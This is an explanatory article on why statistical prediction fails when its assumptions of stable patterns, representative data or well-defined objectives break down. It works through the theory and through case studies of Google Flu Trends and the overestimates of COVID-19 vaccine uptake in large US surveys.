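# When the assumptions behind prediction fail: stable patterns, representative data and well-defined objectives

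## What a prediction method assumes about data and objectives

A statistical or machine-learning prediction method uses past cases with known outcomes to derive a rule for estimating the outcomes of new ones. Banks use such methods to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients will get worse, and mail services to identify spam. Mathematical theory provides strong guarantees about accuracy on new cases, but they hold only if the patterns in the past cases persist, the past cases represent those to come, and the quantity the method minimizes is the one that matters to the people who use it. If one of these conditions fails, a model can pass its developers' tests and still do badly in use.

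### The guarantee for one fixed model

The input $x$ is whatever the forecaster knows about a case, and the label $y$ is the case's outcome. In the theory, each pair $(x, y)$ is a draw from a probability distribution. The training distribution generates the data a model learns from, and the deployment distribution generates the cases it is used on. A model $h$ turns $x$ into a prediction $h(x)$, and a loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ measures how bad that prediction is when the outcome is $y$. For yes-or-no questions the usual choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

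The average loss over the whole distribution is the true risk. The average over the $n$ cases at hand is the empirical risk:

$$L(h)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h(X),Y)],\qquad \hat L(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(X_i),Y_i).$$

With the zero-one loss, the true risk and the empirical risk are both error rates. Nobody observes the true risk, so a prediction method's reliability depends on how far the empirical risk can differ from it.

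The classical answer assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): each case comes separately from one unchanging distribution. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a course text from the University of Copenhagen, derives the guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on averages of independent quantities that stay within fixed limits. For a loss between 0 and 1, and a model that does not depend on the test cases,

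$$\Pr\left(\left|L(h)-\hat L(h)\right|\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right)\le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the risk of being misled that one is willing to accept.

With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\ln 40 \approx 3.69$. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, and the square root is 0.0136. The measured error therefore lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error on the same distribution, with probability at least 95%. With 100 cases the margin would be 13.6 points, and with a million it would be 0.14, because a tenfold gain in precision requires a hundred times as much data. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs or the internal complexity of the model, so a test on data held out from the training source works as well for a huge neural network as for a rule with one threshold.

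The model must be independent of the test cases. Seldin illustrates this with the task of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even day. A rule that memorises half the students makes no mistakes on them but can only guess for the rest, so its training error is zero and its true error is at least 25%. Choosing among many models on one test set also weakens independence, though less severely. If developers compare 1,000 models on the same 10,000 cases and keep the best, the margin of error that covers all 1,000 at once is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single model. The increase is modest because the number of models enters the calculation only through its logarithm, but developers have to count every model they compare. Seldin judges that research groups have heavily overfitted many popular public datasets by trying method after method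 on them and publishing the best results.

### What each assumption contributes

Independence makes the average converge. Hoeffding's proof uses the expectation of an exponential of a sum, which is the expectation of a product of $n$ factors. Independence allows the proof to replace this with a product of $n$ expectations and bound each one separately. Without independence, that step is not justified, and the conclusion can be false. If we toss a fair coin once and write down the result, 0 or 1, 10,000 times, each entry has an expected value of one half, but the average is always 0 or 1, however many copies we add. Real test sets can contain a weaker form of this dependence. If 10,000 X-ray images come from 100 patients, and a model gets all the images of a patient right or all of them wrong, the correct margin is 13.6 percentage points, the same as for 100 independent cases.

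The average result on a test set can forecast future accuracy if the new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, so that any new case could equally well have been in the test set. Hoeffding's inequality in its general form does not require identical distribution. The average of independent draws from a mixture of sources still converges, but to the average for that mixture. Seldin gives the example of a language model that fails because it learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and then has to process tweets. When cases arrive over time, the requirement includes stationarity, meaning that the process producing them does not change.

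Acting on a model's predictions can break the condition. A forecast of congestion on a network link becomes wrong once operators use it to send traffic elsewhere. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a hypothetical lender that finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender grants loans on that basis, every applicant wears Oxfords, and shoes no longer help predict repayment.

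The loss and the label define what counts as a good prediction. The inequality holds whether or not $\ell$ measures something anybody cares about. If the label is a poor proxy for the outcome of interest, the average converges just as fast, but the 1.4 points apply to the error in predicting the proxy.

### When the deployment distribution is a different one

Suppose now that the training distribution is $P$ and the deployment distribution is some other $Q$. Any such difference is a distribution shift. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. "The prediction is wrong" is an event too, namely the set $A$ of pairs $(x, y)$ with $h(x) \neq y$. Hence, for the zero-one loss,

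$$|L_Q(h)-L_P(h)| = |Q(A)-P(A)| \le \sup_B |Q(B)-P(B)| = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

A distance of 0.2 therefore allows the error to change by as much as 20 percentage points. For example, 80% of deployment cases might come from the training distribution and 20% might be of a kind that it never produces. If a model is always right on the familiar cases and always wrong on the new ones, its error rises from 0% to 20%. If a model starts with 5% error, its error rises to 24% if it gets every new case wrong, but falls to 4% if it gets every new case right. So a large distance can lower accuracy but doesn't have to.

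The sample size $n$ does not appear in this bound. Increasing the number of test cases from 10,000 to a million cuts the sampling margin from 1.4 points to 0.14 but leaves the 20 points unchanged. More training data from $P$ may lower the error on $P$, but it does not change the distance between $P$ and $Q$.

As a practical tool total variation has two defects, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, set out to repair. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also counts differences on every conceivable event, including events that no model under consideration could turn into errors. Their replacement is the best-known result in domain adaptation, the study of models that learn in one setting (the source) and work in another (the target). For every model $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$, for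 instance all linear classifiers,

$$\epsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \epsilon_S(h)\ +\ \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T)\ +\ \lambda .$$

Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error on the source, which can be estimated with an ordinary held-out test. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares only the inputs. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class can achieve.

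To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that attains $\lambda$. On target data, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That disagreement rate exceeds the one on source data by at most half the divergence. On source data, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two models' error rates. Together, these inequalities show that the target error of $h$ is at most its source error plus half the divergence plus $\lambda$, which is the sum of the source and target errors of $h^*$. If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 8 percentage points and $\lambda$ is 4 points, the target error is at most 17%.

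Adaptation is possible only if the joint error $\lambda$ is small. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter for a new user. Every user receives a different mix of mail, so the divergence may be large. But people mostly agree on what counts as spam, so one filter could work for all of them, and $\lambda$ is small. If $\lambda$ is large, no model in the class does well on both the source and the target, and the source data can't be used to find a good model for the target.

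Researchers disagree somewhat about how well these quantities can be measured. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a divergence from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the further apart the two sets are. They acknowledge that finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes, so they use approximations. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes the need to search for a worst case as a practical weakness of both the divergence and total variation. Sampling error also makes the bound looser. For linear rules on nine inputs, with 10,000 unlabelled cases from each side, the 2010 theorem adds 57 percentage points at 95% confidence to correct for estimating the divergence (the lemma behind it would support a correction half that size). The bound is therefore more useful for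 showing where error can come from than for computing how large it is.

The term $\lambda$ depends on target labels, which are usually missing. According to *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021), researchers typically assume that $\lambda$ is small, but methods that reshape the data until source and target look alike also change it. Such a method can reduce the measured distance between the domains while raising $\lambda$ unnoticed. A modest number of labelled target cases helps a good deal. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a weighted mixture of source and target errors, and the distance between the domains matters less as the weight moves towards the target data.

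### Covariate, label and concept shift

No method can learn a robust classifier without some restriction on how $P$ and $Q$ relate. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" becomes a "dog" and vice versa. Unlabelled data cannot reveal such a shift, because the inputs are unchanged. A method must therefore assume that some part of the distribution stays the same. The joint distribution factors as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift correspond to the factor that changes.

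In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the model was not trained on cartoons. Assuming that $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same is natural where the input causes the outcome.

In label shift, the frequency of each outcome changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. This assumption suits cases where the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and half the patients in the training data are sick. A patient with the symptom then has a 90% chance of being sick. At a clinic where the symptom is just as common in each group but only 5% of patients are sick, that chance falls to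 32% (0.045 out of 0.140). Without adjustment, the model would still predict 90%.

In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a model that learned the names in one region gives wrong answers in another. When the change happens over time, the usual term is concept drift.

These categories can overlap. In the clinic example $p(y \mid x)$ also changed, from 90% to 32%, so a definition based only on $p(y \mid x)$ would class the case as concept shift. It deserves a separate name because $p(x \mid y)$ did not change, and a correction can make use of that. Usage also varies between authors. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), recognises two main types, covariate shift and what it calls concept or semantic shift. It includes the arrival of new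 classes in the second type, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats.

### Importance weighting and its limit

Covariate shift has a neat remedy on paper. Let $q(x)$ be the density of inputs in training and $p(x)$ their density in deployment. Because $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in both, an average over the deployment distribution equals a weighted average over the training distribution:

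$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\,[\ell(h(X),Y)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(X)}{q(X)}\,\ell(h(X),Y)\right].$$

Each training case receives the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the distribution in deployment and $q$ the distribution in training. Suppose 80% of the training cases are young people and 20% are old, but the two groups are equally common in deployment. The model is wrong on 5% of the young and 20% of the old, so its unweighted error is 8%. The weights are $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ for the young and $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ for the old, which give a weighted error of 12.5%, the correct figure for deployment. The same weights can be used in training to shift the model toward fitting old people better.

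In practice nobody knows the two densities. Dive into Deep Learning describes the common workaround, which is to pool the training inputs with unlabelled inputs from deployment, fit a logistic regression that predicts which pool an input came from, and convert its output into a weight. Practitioners often cap the weights to keep a few cases from dominating, but the correction is then no longer exact.

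Label shift can be corrected in a similar way, with weights $p(y)/q(y)$, which the classifier's error rates help to estimate. In the clinic example, suppose the classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If it flags 14% of the new patients, the share $s$ of sick patients must satisfy $0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.14$, so $s = 0.05$. Sick patients in the training data then get the weight $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$ and healthy ones $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$. The calculation is valid only if the flag rates of 90% and 10% also hold at the new clinic.

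All of this requires coverage, because where $p(x)$ is positive and $q(x)$ is zero, the weight would have to be infinite and there is no training case to attach it to. The estimate can also be unreliable when $q(x)$ is positive but much smaller than $p(x)$. If old people make up 0.1% of 10,000 training cases and half of deployment cases, the ten in the training data get a weight of 500 each, and half of the final estimate depends on them.

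The textbook gives an extreme case from its authors' experience. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy men of that age were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without learning anything about the disease. According to the textbook, conventional methods were unlikely to correct the data. This fits the arithmetic above, because no weight can turn a student's sample into one from a healthy seventy-year-old man. Weighting on inputs also doesn't remove any correlation between being sampled and the answer itself, a problem that the COVID-19 vaccine surveys show on a large scale.

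### How the loss and the label set the target

The loss a model minimises determines which feature of the outcome it estimates. Suppose we predict a quantity $Y$ with a single number $c$. Under squared error, the derivative of $\mathbb{E}[(Y-c)^2]$ with respect to $c$ is $-2(\mathbb{E}[Y]-c)$, which is zero when $c$ is the mean. Under absolute error, if $Y$ is continuous, the derivative of $\mathbb{E}|Y-c|$ is $\Pr(Y<c)-\Pr(Y>c)$, which is zero when $Y$ is equally likely to fall on either side of $c$, making $c$ the median. The same holds at each input $x$, so a flexible model with enough data approaches the mean or the median of the outcomes for that input.

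The mean and the median can be far apart. Suppose five buses are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 24 minutes late. The prediction that minimises squared error is the mean, 6 minutes, which is longer than four of the five delays. The prediction that minimises absolute error is the median, 2 minutes. Both are valid, but they suit different purposes. Someone budgeting for total delay over a year needs the mean, while a passenger asking about a typical day needs the median. If a model predicts one for a person who needs the other, no held-out test scored with the model's own loss will reveal the error.

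When a prediction guides a decision, the loss should reflect what each kind of error costs. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a missed fire costs 3,000,000 and a false alarm costs the 2,000 charged for calling the fire brigade. The alarm should ring when the probability of fire exceeds 2,000/3,002,000, or about 1 in 1,500. For a house worth 10,000,000, the threshold drops to about 1 in 5,000. Under the zero-one loss, which counts both errors equally, the threshold would be one half for both houses, and because fires are rare, an alarm that never rings would have a very low error rate.

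An objective includes both the loss function and the label or reward that enters it, and the label matters as much as the loss. Often the label is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Dive into Deep Learning describes predictive policing systems that learn from recorded crime. Districts with a high forecast get more patrols, the patrols discover more crime there, and the new records raise the next forecast. Such a model may predict recorded crime well but predict poorly where crimes happen.

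Language models are an example of a system trained on several objectives. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), the target is the next word or word fragment of an existing text in initial training, a curated answer in supervised fine-tuning, and a ranking of two candidate answers in preference training. A preference label records which of two answers is better for a given prompt, but not whether either is good.

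### Theories that drop the i.i.d. assumption

Online learning removes the assumption about data entirely. Predictions come in rounds: the algorithm receives $x_t$, predicts, observes the outcome, suffers a loss and adjusts. The outcomes may follow any pattern, including one that an opponent picks to do harm, as when spammers rewrite their messages to slip past a filter. Since low error is out of reach against an arbitrary opponent, the theory bounds the regret instead, the gap between the algorithm's total loss and that of the best fixed rule in hindsight from a chosen set $\mathcal{H}$:

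$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)\;-\;\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(h(x_t),y_t).$$

For a finite set of rules and a bounded loss, standard algorithms keep the regret $R_T$ growing more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the data. These methods instead assume that each outcome arrives soon enough after the prediction to learn from, and that the set contains a good rule. If every rule in the set is wrong half the time, an algorithm with zero regret is also wrong half the time. Regret is measured using whatever loss the designer chose, so the designer still has to choose the right objective.

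Invariance methods still separate training from use, but they need data from several environments, such as different hospitals or different years. They aim to rely only on relations between input and outcome that hold in all of them. Models trained only to minimise average loss are not restricted in this way, and they often pick up what Tamang and colleagues call spurious features. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The engine drew every roadside with the same texture, the detector learned the texture, and in a real car it was useless. Images from a second engine with other textures would have exposed the problem. Invariance methods therefore assume that the training environments differ enough to reveal unstable relations, and that a relation that holds in all of them will hold in the next. Data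 from five hospitals can show that a relation does not hold everywhere, but cannot establish that it will hold in a sixth.

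## Google Flu Trends: search patterns that did not stay the same

In November 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, a public service that estimated how much flu there was in the United States from people's Google searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, already published the weekly percentage of visits to a network of doctors that were for flu-like illness, but each figure appeared one to two weeks late. Flu Trends estimated the same percentage with a delay of about a day. Researchers could later check its estimates against the CDC's figures, and they found that the estimates were badly wrong in 2009 and again from 2011 to 2013.

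### 50 million search terms and 128 weeks

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how a team from Google and the CDC built the system. They counted how often Americans had entered each of the 50 million most common queries in each week from 2003 to 2008, and divided each count by all searches in the same place that week. The model itself had a single input:

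$$\operatorname{logit}(P)=\beta_0+\beta_1\operatorname{logit}(Q)+\varepsilon .$$

Here $P$ is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, $Q$ is the share of searches that use flu-related queries, and $\varepsilon$ is an error term. The function $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ maps shares between 0 and 1 to the full range of real numbers, so that a straight line can fit them.

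The team chose the queries for $Q$ automatically, without using any knowledge about flu. A program fitted the model using one query at a time, for each of 50 million queries in each of nine regions, or 450 million models in total. Each region supplied 128 weekly observations, all from flu seasons between September 2003 and March 2007. The program fitted each model on 96 of those weeks, correlated its estimates with the CDC's figures for the other 32, and did this four times with different weeks held out. It then ranked the queries by their average correlation across the regions. The team added queries to $Q$ from the top of the ranking and stopped at 45, where the fit to held-out weeks was best. The final regression used all 1,152 observations from the nine regions.

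With 50 million candidate queries and only 128 weeks of data, some queries will match the flu figures by luck. If the weeks were independent, the best of 50 million series of random numbers would typically reach a correlation of nearly 0.5 with one region's flu figures. But the weeks are far from independent, because each week's figures resemble those of the week before. If the 128 weeks are only as informative as 20 independent observations, the best random series would reach about 0.9.

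Ginsberg and colleagues guarded against chance matches in two ways. They required a query to match in all nine regions, which is harder to do by luck than matching in one. They also kept 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, out of every step of the selection. Queries that had matched only by luck would rarely keep matching in those weeks, but the final model reached a mean correlation of 0.97.

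However, a held-out test would not rule out queries that matched flu only because they shared its season. The top 100 queries included some about high school basketball, whose season coincides with the flu's. Of the 55 queries ranked just below the 45 used in the model, 19 had nothing to do with flu, and adding number 81, "oscar nominations", sharply reduced the fit. The 45 queries in the model all looked medical, but searches about bronchitis or cold remedies can also follow winter more closely than flu. Because the CDC provided no regional figures outside the flu season, both the training weeks and the test weeks excluded summer, so the test couldn't distinguish queries that track flu from those that track cold weather.

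### The failures, from 2009 to 2015

A new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States in the spring of 2009, after the flu season had ended. Doctors saw a surge of patients, but Flu Trends' national estimates stayed below the normal level from May to August. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten seasons of estimates with official data and found that the system had picked up only 3% of the excess illness in that first wave. In New York City, flu-like illness made up 14.3% of emergency department visits in the worst week, but the corresponding Flu Trends estimate was 1.4%.

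In September 2009, Google replaced the model with one trained on data from the first months of the pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation by Google and CDC staff, reports that the new model used about 160 queries, up from about 40. Searches related to flu complications, such as pneumonia, and their symptoms fell from 48% of the model's search volume to 17%, while searches related to flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69%. The new model followed the autumn wave well, with a national peak of 7.1% compared with the CDC's 7.7%.

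*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the winter of 2012–13, Flu Trends put the national peak at 10.6% of doctor visits. The CDC's data showed a peak of 6.1%, three weeks earlier. Olson and colleagues found that Flu Trends reported 2.7 times the actual excess illness over the whole season.

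Google retrained the model for 2013–14. A year later, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014) acknowledged the overestimates and announced a different model for 2014–15, which would take in CDC data during the season. Google stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 and passed the search data to research groups and the CDC instead (*The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015). The company told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

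Correlation, the usual measure of success, hid much of this because it shows whether two series rise and fall together but ignores their size. An estimate that is always one tenth of the truth has a perfect correlation of 1. Cook and colleagues concluded that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic, although they found a correlation of only 0.29 for the old model in the first wave after leaving out two weeks of intense media coverage. Olson and colleagues kept those weeks in and obtained a squared correlation of 0.91 for the first wave, even though the system had almost entirely missed it. They obtained 0.90 for the 2012–13 season, which the system had exaggerated. They recommended judging such systems on the start, peak and total size of an epidemic as well as on correlation.

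### Overfitting or a change in behaviour?

Lazer and colleagues give two explanations. The first is overfitting, or choosing queries that matched the CDC's past figures for reasons unrelated to flu. Their paper calls the original system "part flu detector, part winter detector", which would explain why it missed an epidemic that started in spring. It adds that the developers had to weed out terms such as those about high school basketball, and should have taken this as a warning. Ginsberg and colleagues say instead that they removed nothing by hand, and that the basketball queries ranked below the cut-off. Even so, the match between basketball searches and flu figures was a warning that queries could fit the data for unrelated reasons.

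Their second explanation is that Google kept changing its search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional searches, so someone looking up flu might be prompted to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms like "fever" or "cough" now returned possible diagnoses. Both changes could raise the number of flu-related searches without any increase in flu cases, which would be a concept shift. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, moved closely with Flu Trends' errors. They argued that alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012–13, which many commentators had blamed, could not account for two years of overestimates, and that the 2009 version had coped with earlier flu scares.

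The evidence on the 2009 failure fits both overfitting and a real change. Cook and colleagues ran the model on single queries. Before the pandemic, "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had all followed the CDC's data closely. During it, the first still did, but the other two fell well short. Searches about bronchitis may only ever have tracked winter illness in general, or they may have tracked flu until a new virus arrived in warm weather and people searched differently. There is also some evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks, which would raise the CDC's percentage of visits for flu-like illness even if the number of infections stayed the same.

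A real change in search patterns explains the errors of 2011 to 2013 better than overfitting does. An overfitted model normally does badly on new data from the start. The revised model tracked flu through the rest of the pandemic and the 2010–11 season, mostly on weeks it had not been trained on, and only then began to err, nearly always in the same direction. The cause of the change is less certain. Google never disclosed the full list of queries, so Lazer and colleagues had to work with Google Correlate, a public tool for finding searches that match a given series, and it returned none of the sample terms that Google had published. Their evidence that changes to the search engine were responsible is therefore circumstantial. Olson and colleagues suspected that the media had changed how people searched and when they sought care, but said that Google's secrecy made the reasons hard to identify.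 The search engine and the media may both have contributed.

### Simple rules and continual refitting

Lazer and colleagues built a model from past CDC figures and the time of year, without any search data. Its average error was 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC data were a better guide to current flu levels than Flu Trends. Combining Flu Trends with the CDC data reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information.

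Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, turned that observation into a method. ARGO stands for "autoregression with Google search data". An autoregression predicts a series from its own past values, and ARGO adds the search terms as further inputs:

$$\hat y_t=\mu+\sum_j \alpha_j\,y_{t-j}+\sum_i \beta_i\,x_{i,t},$$

where $y_{t-j}$ is the CDC's figure from $j$ weeks ago and $x_{i,t}$ is the current frequency of search term $i$. Each week the method estimates all the coefficients again from the previous two years and discards anything older. Two years are only 104 observations, and there are 100 search terms, so the old problem of too many predictors returns. Yang and colleagues deal with it by penalising the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets most of them to exactly zero. On average 14 of the 100 terms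 remain in any week.

They tested ARGO on past data against several alternatives, including a simple rule that repeats last week's CDC figure. The table gives each method's root mean squared error divided by that of the simple rule, so a number above 1 means the method did worse than the rule. "Autoregression" uses the CDC's figures from the last three weeks and no search data.

| Method | 2009 pandemic | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
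|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.77 | 1.11 | 3.02 | 4.45 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Autoregression | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Autoregression plus Flu Trends | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| ARGO | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Flu Trends' 2009 results look respectable partly because they come from the revised model, which was trained on some data from that outbreak. In 2012–13, Flu Trends' error was more than four times that of the simple rule. The comparison slightly favors methods that use last week's CDC figure, because in practice that figure can take up to three weeks to appear.

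ARGO also made mistakes, but it recovered quickly. It underestimated the first week of the 2009 outbreak, then shifted weight from past flu figures to searches and corrected itself a week later. In 2012–13 every search-based method missed the peak, which Yang and colleagues attribute to an unprecedented surge in searching. ARGO was off by one week and Flu Trends by about four. These results come from ARGO's developers, who tested it retrospectively and warn that an abrupt change in the search engine would hurt it too. ARGO can recover only because the CDC publishes actual flu figures within weeks. Later systems also mixed sources. HealthMap, a disease-tracking site, combined Google searches with CDC data, electronic health records and reports from volunteers.

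### When predictions change what they predict

Google changed its search engine to improve the service, and this may have made Flu Trends less reliable, because it depended on people's searches staying the same. In other cases, the prediction itself changes the outcome. Machine-learning researchers have studied this as "performative prediction" since 2020, but the worry is older. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that made it wrong. Later scholars answered that at least one possible forecast would still come true after everyone had reacted to it, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

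The modern theory replaces the fixed distribution of the standard theory with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of cases that arises once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Repeated retraining then means fitting each new model to the data that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, meaning it is the best fit to the data it gives rise to. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), most convergence results assume that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ per unit of change in $\theta$, retraining converges when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma<1$, where $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change and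 $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature.

Suppose a road has a 30-minute delay when nobody sees a forecast, and each minute of forecast delay sends enough drivers elsewhere to cut the real delay by half a minute. A forecast of 30 minutes leads to a delay of 15. Retraining on that delay gives a forecast of 15, which leads to 22.5, then 18.75, and the sequence approaches 20 minutes, where forecast and delay agree. For squared error $\beta/\gamma=1$, so the condition for convergence is that each extra minute of forecast delay changes the real delay by less than a minute. If each forecast minute instead removes 1.2 minutes of delay, a forecast of 10 leads to 18, then 8.4, then 19.9, and the swings keep growing. Retraining moves the forecasts away from 13.6 minutes, even though that forecast would come true.

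Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, publishing a forecast that a bank will fail can set off the withdrawals that make it fail.

Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique. Forecasters in the 1970s estimated equations from past data and used them to simulate new policies, assuming the coefficients would stay the same. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the coefficients reflect decisions based on people's expectations, which change when policy changes. One of his examples concerns consumption. Suppose households spend 90% of whatever income they regard as permanent and ignore temporary gains and losses. If half the variance of past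 income was temporary, a regression will show them spending 45 cents of each extra dollar. A government that uses this figure to predict the effect of a permanent tax cut will predict only half the actual increase in spending, because households will spend 90 cents of each extra dollar.

Lucas accepted that the economic models forecast well over short horizons. He thought this was because forecasters often refitted their equations, gave recent data more weight and corrected for their latest errors. ARGO does much the same for flu. Refitting lets a model adjust to a change once new data arrive, but Google cannot use it to predict how a redesign of its results page would affect the estimates.

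## COVID-19 vaccine surveys: large samples that were not representative

The CDC published counts of COVID-19 vaccinations, so researchers could check vaccine surveys against official figures, as they had with Google Flu Trends. In the first half of 2021, two very large surveys of American adults greatly overestimated the share who had received a dose. The most likely reason is that vaccinated people were more willing to answer a survey about the pandemic.

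### Three surveys and an official count

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the two large surveys with a small one. The largest was the Delphi-Facebook survey, which Facebook ran with the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University. Every day Facebook invited a random sample of its active users to take part. For the Household Pulse survey, the US Census Bureau texted and emailed a random sample of households, but it had a phone number or email address for only about 81% of them. The small survey, by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, used a standing panel that Ipsos recruits by post from a list of addresses. Ipsos gives tablets and internet access to members who have none at home.

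| | Delphi-Facebook | Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Share of invited people who took part | about 1% | 6–8% | about 50% |
| 95% margin of error, in points | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Weighted by education and race | no | yes | yes |
| Error in mid-May 2021, in points | +17 | +14 | +4 |

The margins of error in the table assume a vaccination rate near 50% and allow for the extra variance from unequal weights, but they cover only random sampling error. The Axios-Ipsos intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Household Pulse intervals missed it in almost every wave, and the Delphi-Facebook intervals were far too narrow to include it.

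The CDC's count also has errors, because states report some vaccinations late. Bradley and colleagues used figures that the CDC had since corrected, and tested how a remaining error of up to 10% would affect their results. By mid-May the count was about 60% of adults, so a 10% error would explain about six points of Delphi-Facebook's 17-point gap from the count. The two large surveys also disagreed with each other, which was a sign of trouble even without an official count. In late March they asked similar questions about willingness to get the vaccine, but Delphi-Facebook's state estimates were 8.5 points lower on average, and 16 points lower in some states.

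### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of any sample average is the product of three factors. Suppose $n$ people out of a population of $N$ answer a survey, so the share sampled is $f=n/N$. For each member of the population, let $Y$ be the answer (1 for vaccinated, 0 for unvaccinated), and let $R$ be 1 if the person takes part and 0 otherwise. With $E$ as the average over the whole population, the sample average is $E[RY]/f$, and $E[R]=f$. The error is therefore

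$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\frac{E[RY]}{f}-E[Y]=\frac{E[RY]-E[R]\,E[Y]}{f}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}.$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting these gives

$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between answering and the answer, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. The identity is pure algebra and holds however the sample came about, provided that people answer truthfully.

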